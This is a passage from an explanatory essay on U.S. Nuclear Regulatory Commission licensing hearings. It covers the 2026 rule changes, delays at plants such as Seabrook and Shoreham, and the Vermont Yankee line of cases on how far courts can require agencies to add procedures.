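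Protective orders may become more important. Until November 2025, companies asking the NRC to keep commercial information secret had to address whether publishing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The agency dropped that test because the Supreme Court had rejected it in a 2019 case about the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Federal Register's *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025). The NRC expected the change to save only a little paperwork. But if companies succeed in withholding more, outsiders will have less material on which to base a contention unless they get access under a protective order.

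### Permission that takes effect before the dispute ends

Some license changes take effect before any hearing. This practice grew out of the cleanup after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1980 the NRC allowed the plant's operator to vent radioactive krypton gas from the damaged reactor building without first giving nearby residents the hearing they had requested. The D.C. Circuit ruled in *Sholly v. NRC* that the agency had to hold a requested hearing before amending a license, even if it thought the change posed no significant hazard.

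Congress responded in January 1983 by amending section 189a. The NRC can now put an amendment to an operating license into effect at once, despite a pending hearing request, if it finds "no significant hazards consideration". To qualify, the amendment must not:

- significantly increase the probability or consequences of an accident the NRC has already evaluated;
- create the possibility of a new or different kind of accident;
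- significantly reduce a margin of safety.

The staff normally publish a proposed finding and invite comments. Opponents can still request a hearing on the amendment, but they cannot ask a licensing board to review the finding that lets it take effect before the hearing. This arrangement makes sense for routine changes, such as a revised testing schedule, which a single objector could otherwise delay for months. It works less well for irreversible changes, such as venting krypton from a building, because canceling the amendment after a hearing would not undo the release.

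A board's decision in the applicant's favor generally takes effect immediately, even if the losing party asks the Commission to review it. An intervenor that wants the decision suspended during review must request a stay. The Commission considers whether the intervenor is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and where the public interest lies. Appeals to court do not automatically suspend a license either. Oyster Creek's renewal remained in effect for about two years while Citizens' case was before the Third Circuit.

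### Mandatory hearings

The procedures described so far depend on somebody objecting. The mandatory hearing was supposed to provide a check when nobody objected, but the NRC has reduced it in stages.

Licensing boards ran the early mandatory hearings and examined a wide range of issues. Many of these hearings took years, partly because companies kept making major revisions to their applications, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). After the wave of construction permits in the 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) held only a few mandatory hearings over the next thirty years. In 2010 the commissioners decided to conduct the hearings on combined licenses themselves. A 2024 reform allowed hearings based entirely on written submissions from the applicant and NRC staff.

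Before the hearing could become a public meeting, the NRC had to remove some older rules that stemmed from a 1971 decision, *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*. In that case, the D.C. Circuit held that the AEC could not leave environmental issues out of mandatory hearings that covered safety. The AEC responded by requiring whoever presided to make specific environmental findings, including an independent judgment on whether to issue the permit after weighing its costs, its benefits and the reasonable alternatives.

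In 2007 the NRC deleted the matching list of required findings from another part of its rules but left the environmental ones in place. The NRC (2026) removed those as well, in a rule effective May 15, 2026. It argued that *Calvert Cliffs* had required only equal treatment of safety and the environment, so its rules did not have to require environmental findings in a mandatory hearing once they no longer required safety findings. The rules now treat the two equally by requiring findings on neither, whereas the plaintiffs in 1971 had wanted the agency to take the environment as seriously as safety.

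The same rule clarified that the procedures for contested cases do not apply to mandatory hearings on reactors. About three weeks later, the policy statement turned those hearings into early public meetings. Members of the public can each speak for up to five minutes, in a comment period of up to three hours, and can send written comments for two weeks afterwards. The staff answer what questions they can at the meeting and address the rest in a written summary.

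Three Mile Island Alert, the citizens' group that Epstein had tried to represent in the Susquehanna case, objected in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* (2026) that the new hearing produces no findings or binding outcome. Anyone who wants a judge to rule on a reactor's safety now has to get a contention admitted.

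## How long nuclear hearings take, and attempts to shorten them

The Oyster Creek board ruled on the drywell shell a little over two years after Citizens filed their petition, and the court case ended more than three years after that. The plant lost no operating time to either, because its original license ran until April 2009 and the NRC renewed it that month. Complaints about slow licensing often confuse the length of a hearing with how much it delays a plant.

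### When a long hearing delays a plant

Before a company can run a new reactor, the builders have to finish, the staff have to complete their review, and the board has to rule on any admitted contention. All three can proceed at once, so the hearing delays the plant only if the ruling comes last, and then only by the time between the ruling and the later of the other two. If the staff finish in month 60 and the builders in month 70, a ruling in month 66 causes no delay, even if the hearing has lasted for years, while a ruling in month 76 delays the plant by six months.

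That example fits an operating license, which companies traditionally sought while they were still building. A construction permit or a combined license comes before most of the building work, so a ruling after the staff review can delay the whole project.

Some hearings need not delay a project, because the NRC can approve the application before the hearing ends. It can do this for reactor amendments that pose no significant hazard, license transfers, and most licenses for nuclear materials. Opponents can ask for a stay of the approval, but stays are hard to get. The Commission expects opponents to prove irreparable harm that is "imminent, certain, and great", or to show that they are virtually certain to win.

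For new reactors, the NRC generally held no evidentiary hearing until its staff had finished their review, which made delay likely. Its model schedule then allowed about nine months for the board to reach a decision, and the average case took substantially longer, according to the NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the proposed version of the new hearing rule. If the staff took 18 months, the NRC was unlikely to issue a contested license before month 27. Much of that delay came from holding the hearing after the review, so the agency could shorten the wait by changing that order, without cutting testimony.

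### Seabrook and Shoreham

People who blame hearings for nuclear power's troubles often cite two plants in the Northeast. Both took far longer and cost far more than their owners had planned, and both faced determined opponents.

Public Service Company of New Hampshire planned to build two reactors at Seabrook, near the Massachusetts border, for less than $1 billion. It received construction permits in 1976, finished one reactor in 1986 and obtained a full-power license for it in March 1990. By then that reactor had cost more than $6 billion, and the company had abandoned the other.

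The finished Seabrook reactor waited more than three years for permission to run at full power, mainly because of a dispute over emergency plans. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plans for protecting people within about ten miles of a plant. Part of that area around Seabrook lay in Massachusetts, and in September 1986 Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit plans for the towns there. In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to make it easier to license a plant based on a plan written by the utility. A licensing board approved the utility's plan for the Massachusetts towns in November 1989.

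The licensing hearing in which the parties fought over these plans took up part of the wait. But the board also had to wait for a Massachusetts plan to be written, and a faster hearing would not have shortened that.

The hearing also accounts for little of the decade that construction took. In the late 1970s a dispute over the plant's cooling-water tunnels, much of it before the Environmental Protection Agency, interrupted the work. In 1984 the company stopped building for a time because it was running out of money. New Hampshire did not let it charge customers for the plant until it produced power, so the company had to keep borrowing, and every delay added interest. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 1988.

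The Long Island Lighting Company announced the Shoreham nuclear plant in the mid-1960s at an estimated cost of about $70 million. Hearings on the construction permit opened in 1970, and the company did not get the permit until 1973. This wait supports the complaint that hearings delay construction better than any other part of Shoreham's history, because the company could not build the reactor without the permit.

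Construction then took about a decade, as the company dealt with design changes, new federal requirements and faulty equipment. In August 1983 the crankshaft of an emergency diesel generator broke during testing. New York's utility regulators later found that the company had spent nearly $1.4 billion imprudently and refused to let it recover the money from its customers.

Suffolk County decided in February 1983 that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. The NRC allowed low-power testing in 1985 and granted a full-power license in April 1989, but by then the plant's owner had agreed to sell it to a state authority for one dollar. Shoreham had cost about $5.5 billion and never operated commercially.

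The county was an intervenor and used the hearing to argue its case, but its strongest leverage was that an evacuation would have depended on local police and roads. It would have kept that leverage under any hearing schedule.

### What the NRC has counted

Seabrook and Shoreham are extreme cases, and the NRC's records better show what usually happens. Of the eight combined licenses it has granted for large reactors, four went through an evidentiary hearing. Opponents nearly always requested a hearing on large-reactor applications for combined licenses or early site permits. They often contested license renewals but rarely amendments to reactor licenses.

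Over the past twenty years, the NRC granted hearing requests in 60 percent of the proceedings where petitioners filed them, and it forecasts the same rate for the next five years. Petitioners obtained hearings more often than the strict rules might suggest, although boards rejected most individual contentions. The NRC warns that any projection from these figures is very uncertain.

None of these numbers measures delay. Measuring it would require comparing the date of each board's decision with the dates on which the staff and the builders finished. Even if a license was late, that might not have changed much. Of the eight projects with combined licenses, only Vogtle in Georgia has produced working reactors, so something other than the licensing hearing has prevented the others from doing so.

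Reviews can also run long without a contested hearing. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes advanced reactors, describes one case in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025). The original certification of Westinghouse's AP1000, the design used at Vogtle, took from March 2002 to January 2006. Amendments to meet new requirements, including protection against aircraft impacts, then took until December 2011. The NRC certifies designs by rulemaking, so a licensing board's contested hearing did not cause that delay.

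The Nuclear Innovation Alliance still considers hearings a cause of licensing delay. It lists hearing formats and the rules for admitting contentions among the NRC's own procedural choices that delay licensing the longest. It also lists the scope of advisory committee reviews and the order in which managers and lawyers check the work. The Alliance adds that timing also depends on whether the applicant is ready.

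Orrick's lawyers make the sharper complaint that problems in contested hearings often have nothing to do with a material safety or environmental issue. The Shearon Harris case, with its 500 proposed contentions, fits that description, but Oyster Creek fits it poorly because the dispute there was about a corroded safety structure.

### What intervenors have contributed to safety

The case for shortening hearings also depends on what problems they uncover. Besides the mistakes that intervenors found at Browns Ferry and Black Fox, one of the clearest examples is the Byron plant in Illinois, where the Rockford League of Women Voters and other groups challenged the plant's safety, including its construction quality. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating license because it lacked confidence in how the owner, Commonwealth Edison, had checked its contractors' work.

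The company had already begun a program to reinspect that work. An appeal board sent the case back so that the licensing board could hear evidence about the program. The further hearing supplied the evidence the board had lacked in January to trust the construction, and in October it allowed the license. Critics of hearings could still call this a false alarm, since the plant opened without major rebuilding.

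A count of denied licenses would miss changes like the measurements Exelon added at Oyster Creek after Citizens petitioned. There may be more such cases, because the NRC forecasts that in four of every nine proceedings where it grants a hearing request, the parties or the board will resolve the dispute before an evidentiary hearing. Some of these disputes will end because a company improves its application, and others because the contention was weak. Without a record of how many end for each reason, nobody can tell how much a typical hearing improves safety.

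### Deadlines from Congress and the president

In July 2024 the ADVANCE Act set deadlines for a narrow group of combined licenses, those to build an approved design at an existing reactor site or on similar land next to one. Counting from the day it accepts such an application, the NRC has 18 months to complete its safety and environmental reviews, 24 months to finish any hearings, and 25 months to make a final decision.

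President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, went much further. It directed the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of any existing one within a year, and to set shorter deadlines where it could. It also directed the NRC to streamline public hearings and to weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

The NRC concluded that its hearing procedures would miss these deadlines in most contested cases, usually by a wide margin. It gained some time by not counting appeals, since a license can be issued before they are decided.

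The NRC has been cutting other steps too. In June 2026 it replaced mandatory hearings with early public meetings. In November it announced that its reactor safeguards committee would focus on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

### The March 2026 proposal

On March 3, 2026, the NRC published its plan for contested hearings, which aimed to finish most cases in 8 to 14 months and the simplest ones sooner. The most important change was to begin the evidentiary hearing as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention, while the staff are still reviewing the application.

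To make that possible, the NRC wanted the parties to produce more evidence at the start. Early filings had dealt with whether a contention deserved a hearing. The proposal would also require the applicant to answer each contention on its merits, with documents and sworn statements, and would let the petitioner reply with new evidence. The board would ignore this material when deciding whether to admit the contention. If it admitted one, the parties would already know most of each other's case.

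The board would also decide on standing separately and earlier, so it would not spend time on the contentions of petitioners who lack standing.

Other changes dealt with how cases drift:

- Boards had often extended deadlines for ordinary reasons, such as a complex application or a lawyer's other cases. Under the proposal, a party would need an extraordinary event outside its control, such as illness or severe weather. An extension that threatened the schedule for the whole case would require "unavoidable and extreme circumstances". The NRC's example is a delay that a board allowed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when security information was unavailable.
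- A series of late contentions could keep a case open until the staff finished their review, even if the board admitted none of them. The proposal set a date on which the record would close. Anyone with a later contention would have to show that it raised a significant issue and would probably affect the outcome.
- A late request for a hearing could hold up a license while it was pending. Under the proposal, it would have no such effect unless the board found good cause for the late filing.
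- Boards would no longer have to hold an oral hearing by default. In most cases they could decide from written evidence, though a party could still ask to cross-examine a witness.

Some of the proposed cuts would have little effect. No board had used the formal subpart G procedure for disputes about eyewitnesses or motives since the 2004 rule created that option. The NRC found only two cases since 2004 in which a board had allowed discretionary intervention, the route for people without standing. In one, the intervenor turned out to have standing anyway, and in the other, the Commission reversed the decision.

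### A timetable for a complex case

The table follows the March proposal for the most complex applications, such as a permit to build a reactor whose design the NRC has not approved. Day 0 is the day the hearing notice appears in the Federal Register.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 30 | Petitioners request a hearing and explain their standing. |
| 40 | The applicant and the staff answer on standing. |
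| 47 | Petitioners reply. |
| 60 | Petitioners file their contentions. |
| 67 | The board rules on standing. |
| 85 | The applicant answers the contentions, with evidence. The staff answer too, but can leave out the merits. |
| 92 | Petitioners reply, with evidence. |
| 127 | The board decides which contentions to admit. |
| 147 | The parties disclose relevant documents. |
| 237 | The board decides the case, and the record closes. |
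| 257 | A losing party asks the Commission for review. |
| 284 | The other parties have answered, and the losing party has replied. |
| 344 | The Commission aims to decide the appeal. |

The NRC left enough time to resolve a new contention within 18 months. If a petitioner filed one just after day 237, the board would decide whether to admit it by about day 289 and rule on it by about day 379. An appeal could end around day 486.

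These dates assume that the hearing starts on day 127, but the staff can delay it. If they join the case without a final position on the contention, the board waits until they are ready, and its 110 days to decide start then. The board also waits if the applicant or the staff ask it to dismiss the contention. The deadlines are therefore strictest for petitioners and judges. Under the proposal, the staff were to prioritize these contentions, but they had no fixed deadline for reaching a position.

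The earlier closing date could have made it harder for Citizens to get a hearing in the Oyster Creek case. The proposal set the date for license renewals at 212 days after the notice, which would have been April 2006 for Oyster Creek. Exelon expanded its measurement program again in June, and three days later Citizens filed the contention that eventually went to a hearing. Under the proposed rule, they would probably have had to show, before seeing most of Exelon's evidence, that their criticism was likely to affect the outcome. The old rules required them only to base the criticism on new information and meet the ordinary standard for contentions.

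### What the final rule kept

The final rule, which the NRC announced on October 30, 2026, kept the central idea of holding the hearing alongside the staff's review. It also kept firm schedules and arranged them in three tracks called Standard, Focused and Expedited, according to Newsroom America. The agency intends to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months. Each hearing notice must now give a "Standard Hearing Completion Date", the date by which the case is supposed to end.

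According to Gayed, the March proposal's filing periods of 60, 45 and 30 days were also kept, as was the move of uranium enrichment plants to subpart L. The announcement did not mention the proposals about lawyers, disclosure or discretionary intervention.

The rule applies only to hearing opportunities that open on or after December 3. No contested case has yet gone through the new process, so the one-year and six-month timelines are still targets.

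### Who does the extra work

The NRC projected that almost all the savings from its March proposal would come from people spending fewer hours on each case. It assumed there would be 15 contested proceedings a year from 2026 to 2030.

| Group | Hours per case, old rules | Hours per case, proposal | Savings over five years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 3,925 | 3,300 | $21.5 million |
| Licensing boards and appeals staff | 4,700 | 3,450 | $14.8 million |
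| NRC staff | 4,150 | 3,050 | $13.0 million |
| Petitioners | 1,950 | 1,650 | $2.7 million |

The NRC subtracted $0.3 million for writing the final rule and arrived at $51.7 million. The estimate is rough because the agency had limited data on its own staff's hours and none on anyone else's. It assumed applicants spend slightly less time than the staff, and petitioners half as much time as applicants.

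The figures also leave out the most important effects. Under the old rules, a contested case would cost everyone involved about $3.8 million in labor, which is little compared with the price of a large reactor. A company cares much more about opening months earlier, but the NRC didn't estimate the value of that or the cost of a safety problem that a faster hearing might miss.

Front-loading the evidence also makes more work for companies, which must prepare a full answer to every contention even though boards reject most contentions. The NRC conceded this in March and asked whether it should limit the requirement to the cases where speed matters most. In return, companies can expect shorter cases on a more predictable schedule, according to Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*.

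Petitioners would get a similar trade but have fewer people to do the work. In an ordinary case they have 45 days instead of 60 to study an application and find experts. Under the proposal they would then have a week to respond to the company's evidence. The NRC answered that petitioners already had to support their contentions with facts or expert opinion, and that many already submitted signed statements from experts. It also said it was refining the standard for contentions without raising it. Even if the standard is no higher, a group that relies on one volunteer engineer may struggle to meet it in the time allowed.

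The proposed requirement that groups use lawyers could matter more than the deadlines. Individuals could still represent themselves, as Epstein did in the Susquehanna case, but a citizens' group, town or county could no longer send one of its officers. The NRC said that people without legal training had often misunderstood its procedures, filed papers the rules did not allow and failed to state their claims clearly. It expected the requirement to raise petitioners' average labor cost only from $296 to $328 an hour, because many groups already hire lawyers. The increase would be much larger for a group that does not. Experienced Washington litigators cost several hundred dollars an hour, according to the NRC's figures, and Congress does not let the agency help pay.

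In most cases, the staff would also stop compiling a file on the application and disclosing documents to the parties. Only the applicant and the petitioners would have to make disclosures. The NRC reasoned that most of the staff's material is already in its online library, that the applicant would disclose much of the rest, and that the staff are neutral. This reasoning is persuasive for disputes about the applicant's safety analysis, but weaker for environmental contentions, where the staff have to defend their own study and may hold documents that the applicant has never seen.

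The old rules barred NRC staff from presenting a position on environmental issues at a hearing until they had published their final environmental impact statement. The NRC proposed dropping that restriction because the final statement might not appear until near the end of the review. Under the proposal, a board could rule on a study that was still changing, and opponents would have to file again if the final version created a new problem.

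Judge Cotter proposed a later deadline to avoid arguments based on an incomplete record. The 2026 rule saves time at the risk of such arguments. Its defenders can reply that an early hearing finds mistakes while they are still easy to fix, and that a petitioner with new information can file again. How well this works will depend on how boards treat those later filings.

The NRC also asked for views on a more radical alternative, in which people with standing would comment on a proposed license and the agency would have to give them a decision on their comments. They would not have to draft an admissible contention, but they would not get a contention-based hearing either. They could have raised objections much more easily, but would have found it much harder to test the company's answer. The final rule kept contention-based hearings, with licensing board judges still expected to preside.

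## Vermont Yankee and the limit on procedures added by courts

The NRC could rewrite its hearing process in 2026 largely because Congress had left most of the details to the agency. Opponents of the new process can sue, but a court generally cannot order more cross-examination or a longer timetable just because it thinks they would improve the hearings. The U.S. Supreme Court set that limit in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), a dispute about a New England reactor and its waste.

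### A question moved out of the hearing

In December 1967 the AEC gave the Vermont Yankee company a permit to build a reactor in Vernon, Vermont. The company later applied for an operating license. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, objected, and a hearing opened in August 1971.

The licensing board refused to consider how reprocessing the plant's used fuel, or disposing of the resulting waste, would affect the environment. An appeal board agreed in June 1972 because it thought nobody could predict these effects over the plant's forty-year life, and that the AEC should study them when a company applied to build a reprocessing or disposal plant. By then, the reactor would already have produced the waste. Lawyers later told the D.C. Circuit that the plant would generate about 160 pounds of plutonium waste a year, which would have to stay isolated for 250,000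 years.

In November 1972 the AEC opened a rulemaking on the question, since every reactor of this type produces similar waste. It proposed either to ignore the effects as slight or to quantify them in a table, known as Table S-3. Licensing boards would add the table's numbers to the costs and benefits of each plant.

The AEC held a two-day hearing on the proposal in February 1973. Participants could make statements and answer the hearing board's questions, but they could not demand documents or cross-examine each other. In April 1974 the AEC adopted the table, called the effects "relatively insignificant", and ruled out further discussion of them in individual licensing cases.

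### The testimony on waste

Almost all of the AEC's information on disposing of the most dangerous waste came from a 20-page statement by Frank Pittman, the head of its waste management division. He described a warehouse where canisters of waste would sit in pools of water for up to a century while the government looked for a permanent site. He gave the facility less than two pages and a few schematic drawings, and did not say where it might be built or what it would cost.

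Pittman called a meltdown of the stored waste "incredible". He said several cooling systems would have to fail one after another and operators would have about a week to respond. He cited no studies. The AEC had recently shelved a plan to bury waste in salt mines, partly because the mines might flood, but its staff's report attributed the decision only to "subsequent events". The staff copied much of Pittman's statement into the final version of that report, published after the comment period.

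NRDC and its allies had few details to attack, so they raised broader objections. They pointed out that the AEC had ignored its own experience with waste from weapons production, and that no human institution had ever guarded anything for a thousand years. The AEC adopted the rule without answering either point.

### Bazelon's case for better procedures

In 1976, the D.C. Circuit struck down the parts of the rule on reprocessing and waste in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Chief Judge David Bazelon, who wrote the opinion, objected that nobody outside the agency had been able to check Pittman's claims, though he did not say they were wrong.

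Bazelon listed ways the agency could have drawn out the evidence, including document discovery, panels of outside experts, money for intervenors' own research and limited cross-examination. He did not order the agency to use any of them. He wrote that it might need several, or might manage with its existing procedures if it applied them more carefully.

In a separate statement, Bazelon said he concentrated on procedure because judges are not competent to weigh technical evidence, such as whether a pool of water will keep nuclear waste cool. They can still check whether critics saw the data and whether the agency answered them. He thought this would intrude less on the agency's work than trying to master the science, and would lead to better decisions. He called compulsory cross-examination "radical therapy" that could slowly kill the patient, and he did not want every rulemaking to become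 a trial.

Judge Edward Tamm agreed that the case should go back to the agency, but only because the record was too thin. He thought the agency could produce any research behind Pittman's conclusions without holding another hearing. Tamm compared Bazelon's instructions to a standardized test whose answer choices include "all of the above" and "none of the above".

Tamm had a point, because an agency reading Bazelon's opinion could not know which procedures would satisfy the court. But his solution relied on the agency to volunteer research that it had not produced during the rulemaking.

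### The Supreme Court's answer

In April 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision 7–0. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the D.C. Circuit had struck down the rule mainly because it disliked the procedures, and that it had no power to strike down a rule on that ground. For an ordinary rule, the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish a notice, consider written comments and briefly explain the result. Courts generally may not require procedures beyond these, though an agency may choose to add them.

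Rehnquist argued that if judges could ask after the fact whether an agency had picked the best procedures, nobody could predict how they would rule. Agencies would protect themselves by holding a full trial-type hearing on every rule, and informal rulemaking would lose its advantages. That fear seems reasonable here, since an agency loss in court could put in doubt every license that relied on Table S-3.

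He also objected that the D.C. Circuit had used hindsight. It had judged the procedures by the record they produced, but the agency had to choose them before it knew what the record would contain.

Finally, he rejected the assumption that extra procedures always produce a better record. An agency making an informal rule can rely on material from outside the hearing, so the rule's validity depends on whether the agency followed the statute and can justify the result. Congress had set the minimum steps in 1946 as a compromise between opposing political forces, and the Court did not want judges to reopen it.

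The Court left some exceptions:

- An agency must follow any procedures that a statute requires.
- The Constitution may require more when an agency singles out a very small number of people for individual reasons.
- "Extremely compelling circumstances" might justify more, though the Court did not say what these would be.
- A court might be able to step in if an agency abandoned a long-settled practice with no justification at all. The Court did not decide this.

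NRDC tried to use the last of these, citing three earlier rulemakings in which the agency had supposedly allowed cross-examination. The Court said three out of many did not make a settled practice. Opponents of the NRC's 2026 changes could point to a much longer tradition of hearings on the staff's finished review. But they would still have to show that the NRC had no justification for ending it, and the NRC published its reasons.

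### The Midland reactors

The same opinion dealt with two reactors that Consumers Power wanted to build in Midland, Michigan. A coalition of environmental groups and the United Automobile Workers, known in the case as Saginaw, intervened and filed 119 environmental contentions. Seventeen concerned energy conservation, which might have made the plant unnecessary.

Saginaw then stayed away from the hearings on environmental issues in May and June 1972. It told the board that it had "no conventional findings of fact to set forth". The board granted the construction permit and said it was not its job to judge whether people were using electricity properly. Consumers Power had already begun construction in 1970 under a special exemption, according to a later Nuclear Regulatory Commission document on the case.

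In late 1973 the agency ruled in another case that boards should not automatically exclude evidence about conservation. Saginaw asked it to reopen the Midland case. The agency refused, because an intervenor first had to point to conservation measures that:

- were reasonably available;
- could together reduce demand enough to make the plant unnecessary;
- were open to a reasonable degree of proof.

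The intervenor did not have to prove its case at this stage, but it had to show enough to make "reasonable minds" look further.

The D.C. Circuit thought this asked too much. In its view, the agency was more than an umpire and should have investigated a serious alternative itself once someone had raised it. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that intervenors must "structure their participation so that it is meaningful" and make their position clear to the agency. It also judged the board by what was known in 1972, before the oil shortages of 1973 made conservation a serious subject in Washington.

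The D.C. Circuit had also found fault with a report by the agency's expert committee on reactor safety, which mentioned "other problems" common to large reactors without explaining them in terms the public could understand. The Supreme Court replied that the committee's earlier reports on these problems were publicly available and that no member of the public had asked for an explanation. It wrote that undoing years of review for this reason "borders on the Kafkaesque".

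Saginaw had skipped the hearing at which it could have explained its position, which made it easy for the Court to side with the agency. The case would have been harder if the group had attended every session but could not afford an energy economist. The Court's reasoning applies to such a group too, and it supports the strict standard for contentions that the NRC adopted in 1989.

### What courts can still require

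In 1978 the Supreme Court told the D.C. Circuit to consider Tamm's question, whether the agency had justified the waste rule, rather than upholding the rule itself. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts must set aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful, and a decision can fail that test even if the agency followed every required step.

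By then the agency had reopened the subject. It admitted in 1976 that a permanent waste repository might fail, and it later let participants suggest questions for the hearing board to ask witnesses. It adopted an interim table in 1977 and a final one in 1979. The final table still assumed that nothing would leak from a sealed repository, but the agency now explained how that assumption could be wrong. Water might get in after an earthquake fault opened, a meteor struck or people dug into the site. The staff had also modeled the consequences of a leak and found them small.

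In 1982 the D.C. Circuit struck down all three versions of the table. Bazelon, again writing for the court, accepted that the agency could settle a question common to all reactors in a single rule. But the agency had admitted it was uncertain about leaks and then entered them in the table as zero, so the uncertainty could never count against any plant.

The Supreme Court reversed him again, by eight votes to none, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice Sandra Day O'Connor emphasized that the table had a limited purpose and did not select a disposal site or method. She also accepted that the agency had offset its optimism about leaks with the pessimistic assumption, elsewhere in the table, that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the repository closed. She wrote that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency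 makes predictions "at the frontiers of science".

Bazelon thought scientific uncertainty called for closer attention to procedure, while O'Connor thought it called for more deference to the agency. Her approach still requires the agency to disclose the uncertainty and explain its choice. Under that requirement, Pittman's statement would have been much harder to defend than the 1979 explanation.

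Despite the better explanation, the agency again found in Vermont Yankee's favor when it recalculated the plant's costs and benefits with the interim table. As Environmental Law Reporter (1983) pointed out, the agency had in effect decided that the risks of long-term storage would not affect whether any plant got a license. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky had wanted the agency to confront whether it should license any reactors at all, given the problem of waste, though he doubted that the table would ever decide an individual case.

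### Decisions made without a hearing

*Vermont Yankee* was mainly about rulemaking. The Supreme Court applied it to individual decisions in 1990, in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal agency that insures private pensions, had ordered LTV, a steel company in bankruptcy, to take back responsibility for pension plans that the agency had terminated. LTV said the order could eventually raise the agency's claim against it from about $2 billion to more than $3 billion.

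A court of appeals found the agency's process unfair because the agency had not told LTV what material it would rely on or given the company an adequate chance to respond with its own evidence. The Supreme Court reversed because neither the pension statute nor the Administrative Procedure Act gave LTV those rights. The agency had used informal adjudication, for which the Act sets only minimal requirements.

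The Court also explained that agencies must still give reasons for their decisions. A court can send a decision back if it cannot tell from the record why the agency acted, but not just because a party deserved a larger role. A company denied a license under a statute that provides no hearing could therefore demand an explanation, but usually could not question the officials or experts behind the denial.

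### What the word "hearing" requires

Because courts cannot add procedures of their own, the procedures an agency must follow depend largely on the words Congress used. The NRC justified its informal hearings in 2004 on the ground that section 189a uses the word "hearing" without qualification.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Co.* (1973). Congress had allowed the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads' use of each other's freight cars "after hearing". To ease a chronic shortage of cars, the commission proposed new charges and invited written statements. Two railroads demanded an oral hearing, but the commission refused. The Court ruled that the written process was a sufficient hearing because the statute did not call for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing" or otherwise make that intention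 clear.

*Vermont Yankee* concerned a general rule. The argument for testing evidence is stronger when an agency decides a single license, and courts have disagreed about what "hearing" means in that setting. In *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League v. Costle* (1978), which concerned the Seabrook plant's cooling water, the First Circuit presumed that a "public hearing" on a permit had to be formal. It abandoned that presumption in *Dominion Energy Brayton Point v. Johnson* (2006) and accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's view that an informal hearing was enough.

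The First Circuit reached the 2006 result by applying *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Courts now have the final word on what statutes mean, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*. A judge would therefore have to decide independently whether section 189a requires a formal hearing and whether a public meeting counts as a mandatory hearing. The First Circuit left the first question open when it upheld the NRC's 2004 rule.

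The NRC could still win both arguments, because *Florida East Coast* remains good law and a court may conclude that Congress meant to leave the details to the agency. The government may also be able to defend the NRC with legal arguments the agency didn't make itself. Courts normally judge an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency gave at the time, but according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a recent D.C. Circuit opinion by Judge Henderson suggests that this limit may no longer apply to purely legal questions about a statute's meaning.

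People drafting a licensing law can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing their words carefully:

| What the statute provides | What a party can expect |
|---|---|
| No hearing | The Act's minimal requirements for informal adjudication, and an explanation that a court can review. |
| "A hearing" | Possibly only written submissions. In licensing cases, a court may have to decide whether Congress meant more. |
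| A decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing" | An impartial presiding official, a right to present and rebut evidence, and a decision based only on the record. Cross-examination is available when a full disclosure of the facts requires it. |
| The same words, plus a right to question witnesses in person | Live questioning, even if the agency would prefer to work from documents. |

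The last row matters because the Administrative Procedure Act makes an exception for initial licenses. Even in a formal case, the agency can take all the evidence in writing if this does not prejudice a party. A legislature that wants live testimony could write:

> The agency shall decide a contested application on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing. Each party may cross-examine in person any witness whose evidence bears on a disputed material fact.

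This clause would also require the agency to hold live cross-examination in disputes it could settle just as well on paper, and only Congress could change that. The clause does not cover who may become a party or whether the license can take effect before the hearing ends. Drafters would have to address both points separately, and either could matter more to an objector than the right to cross-examine.

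### Critics, defenders and the courts today

Lawyers disagreed about *Vermont Yankee* from the start. Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) described the ruling's likely impact as "widely disputed". In the Harvard Law Review that year, Richard Stewart criticized the Court for cutting off the lower courts' experiments with procedures that offered more than a bare comment period but less than a trial. Clark Byse defended the ruling in the same volume, arguing that Congress had left the choice of extra procedures to agencies.

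Other critics think the lower courts have not followed the decision closely enough. In *Reprocessing Vermont Yankee* (2007), Jack Beermann and Gary Lawson argued that courts still enforce several requirements that have no basis in the Administrative Procedure Act. One of their examples is an agency's duty to publish the technical studies behind a proposed rule so that people can comment on them. That duty would have helped NRDC in 1973, and it is close to what Bazelon wanted.

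Bazelon quoted Judge Henry Friendly's observation that it often makes little difference whether a court faults an agency for bad procedures or for thin evidence, since the agency has to do more work either way. But this is true only if critics can show, without discovery or cross-examination, that something is missing from the record.

*Vermont Yankee* is neutral on the length of hearings. An agency could rely on it to give intervenors more cross-examination as easily as the NRC can rely on it to give them less.

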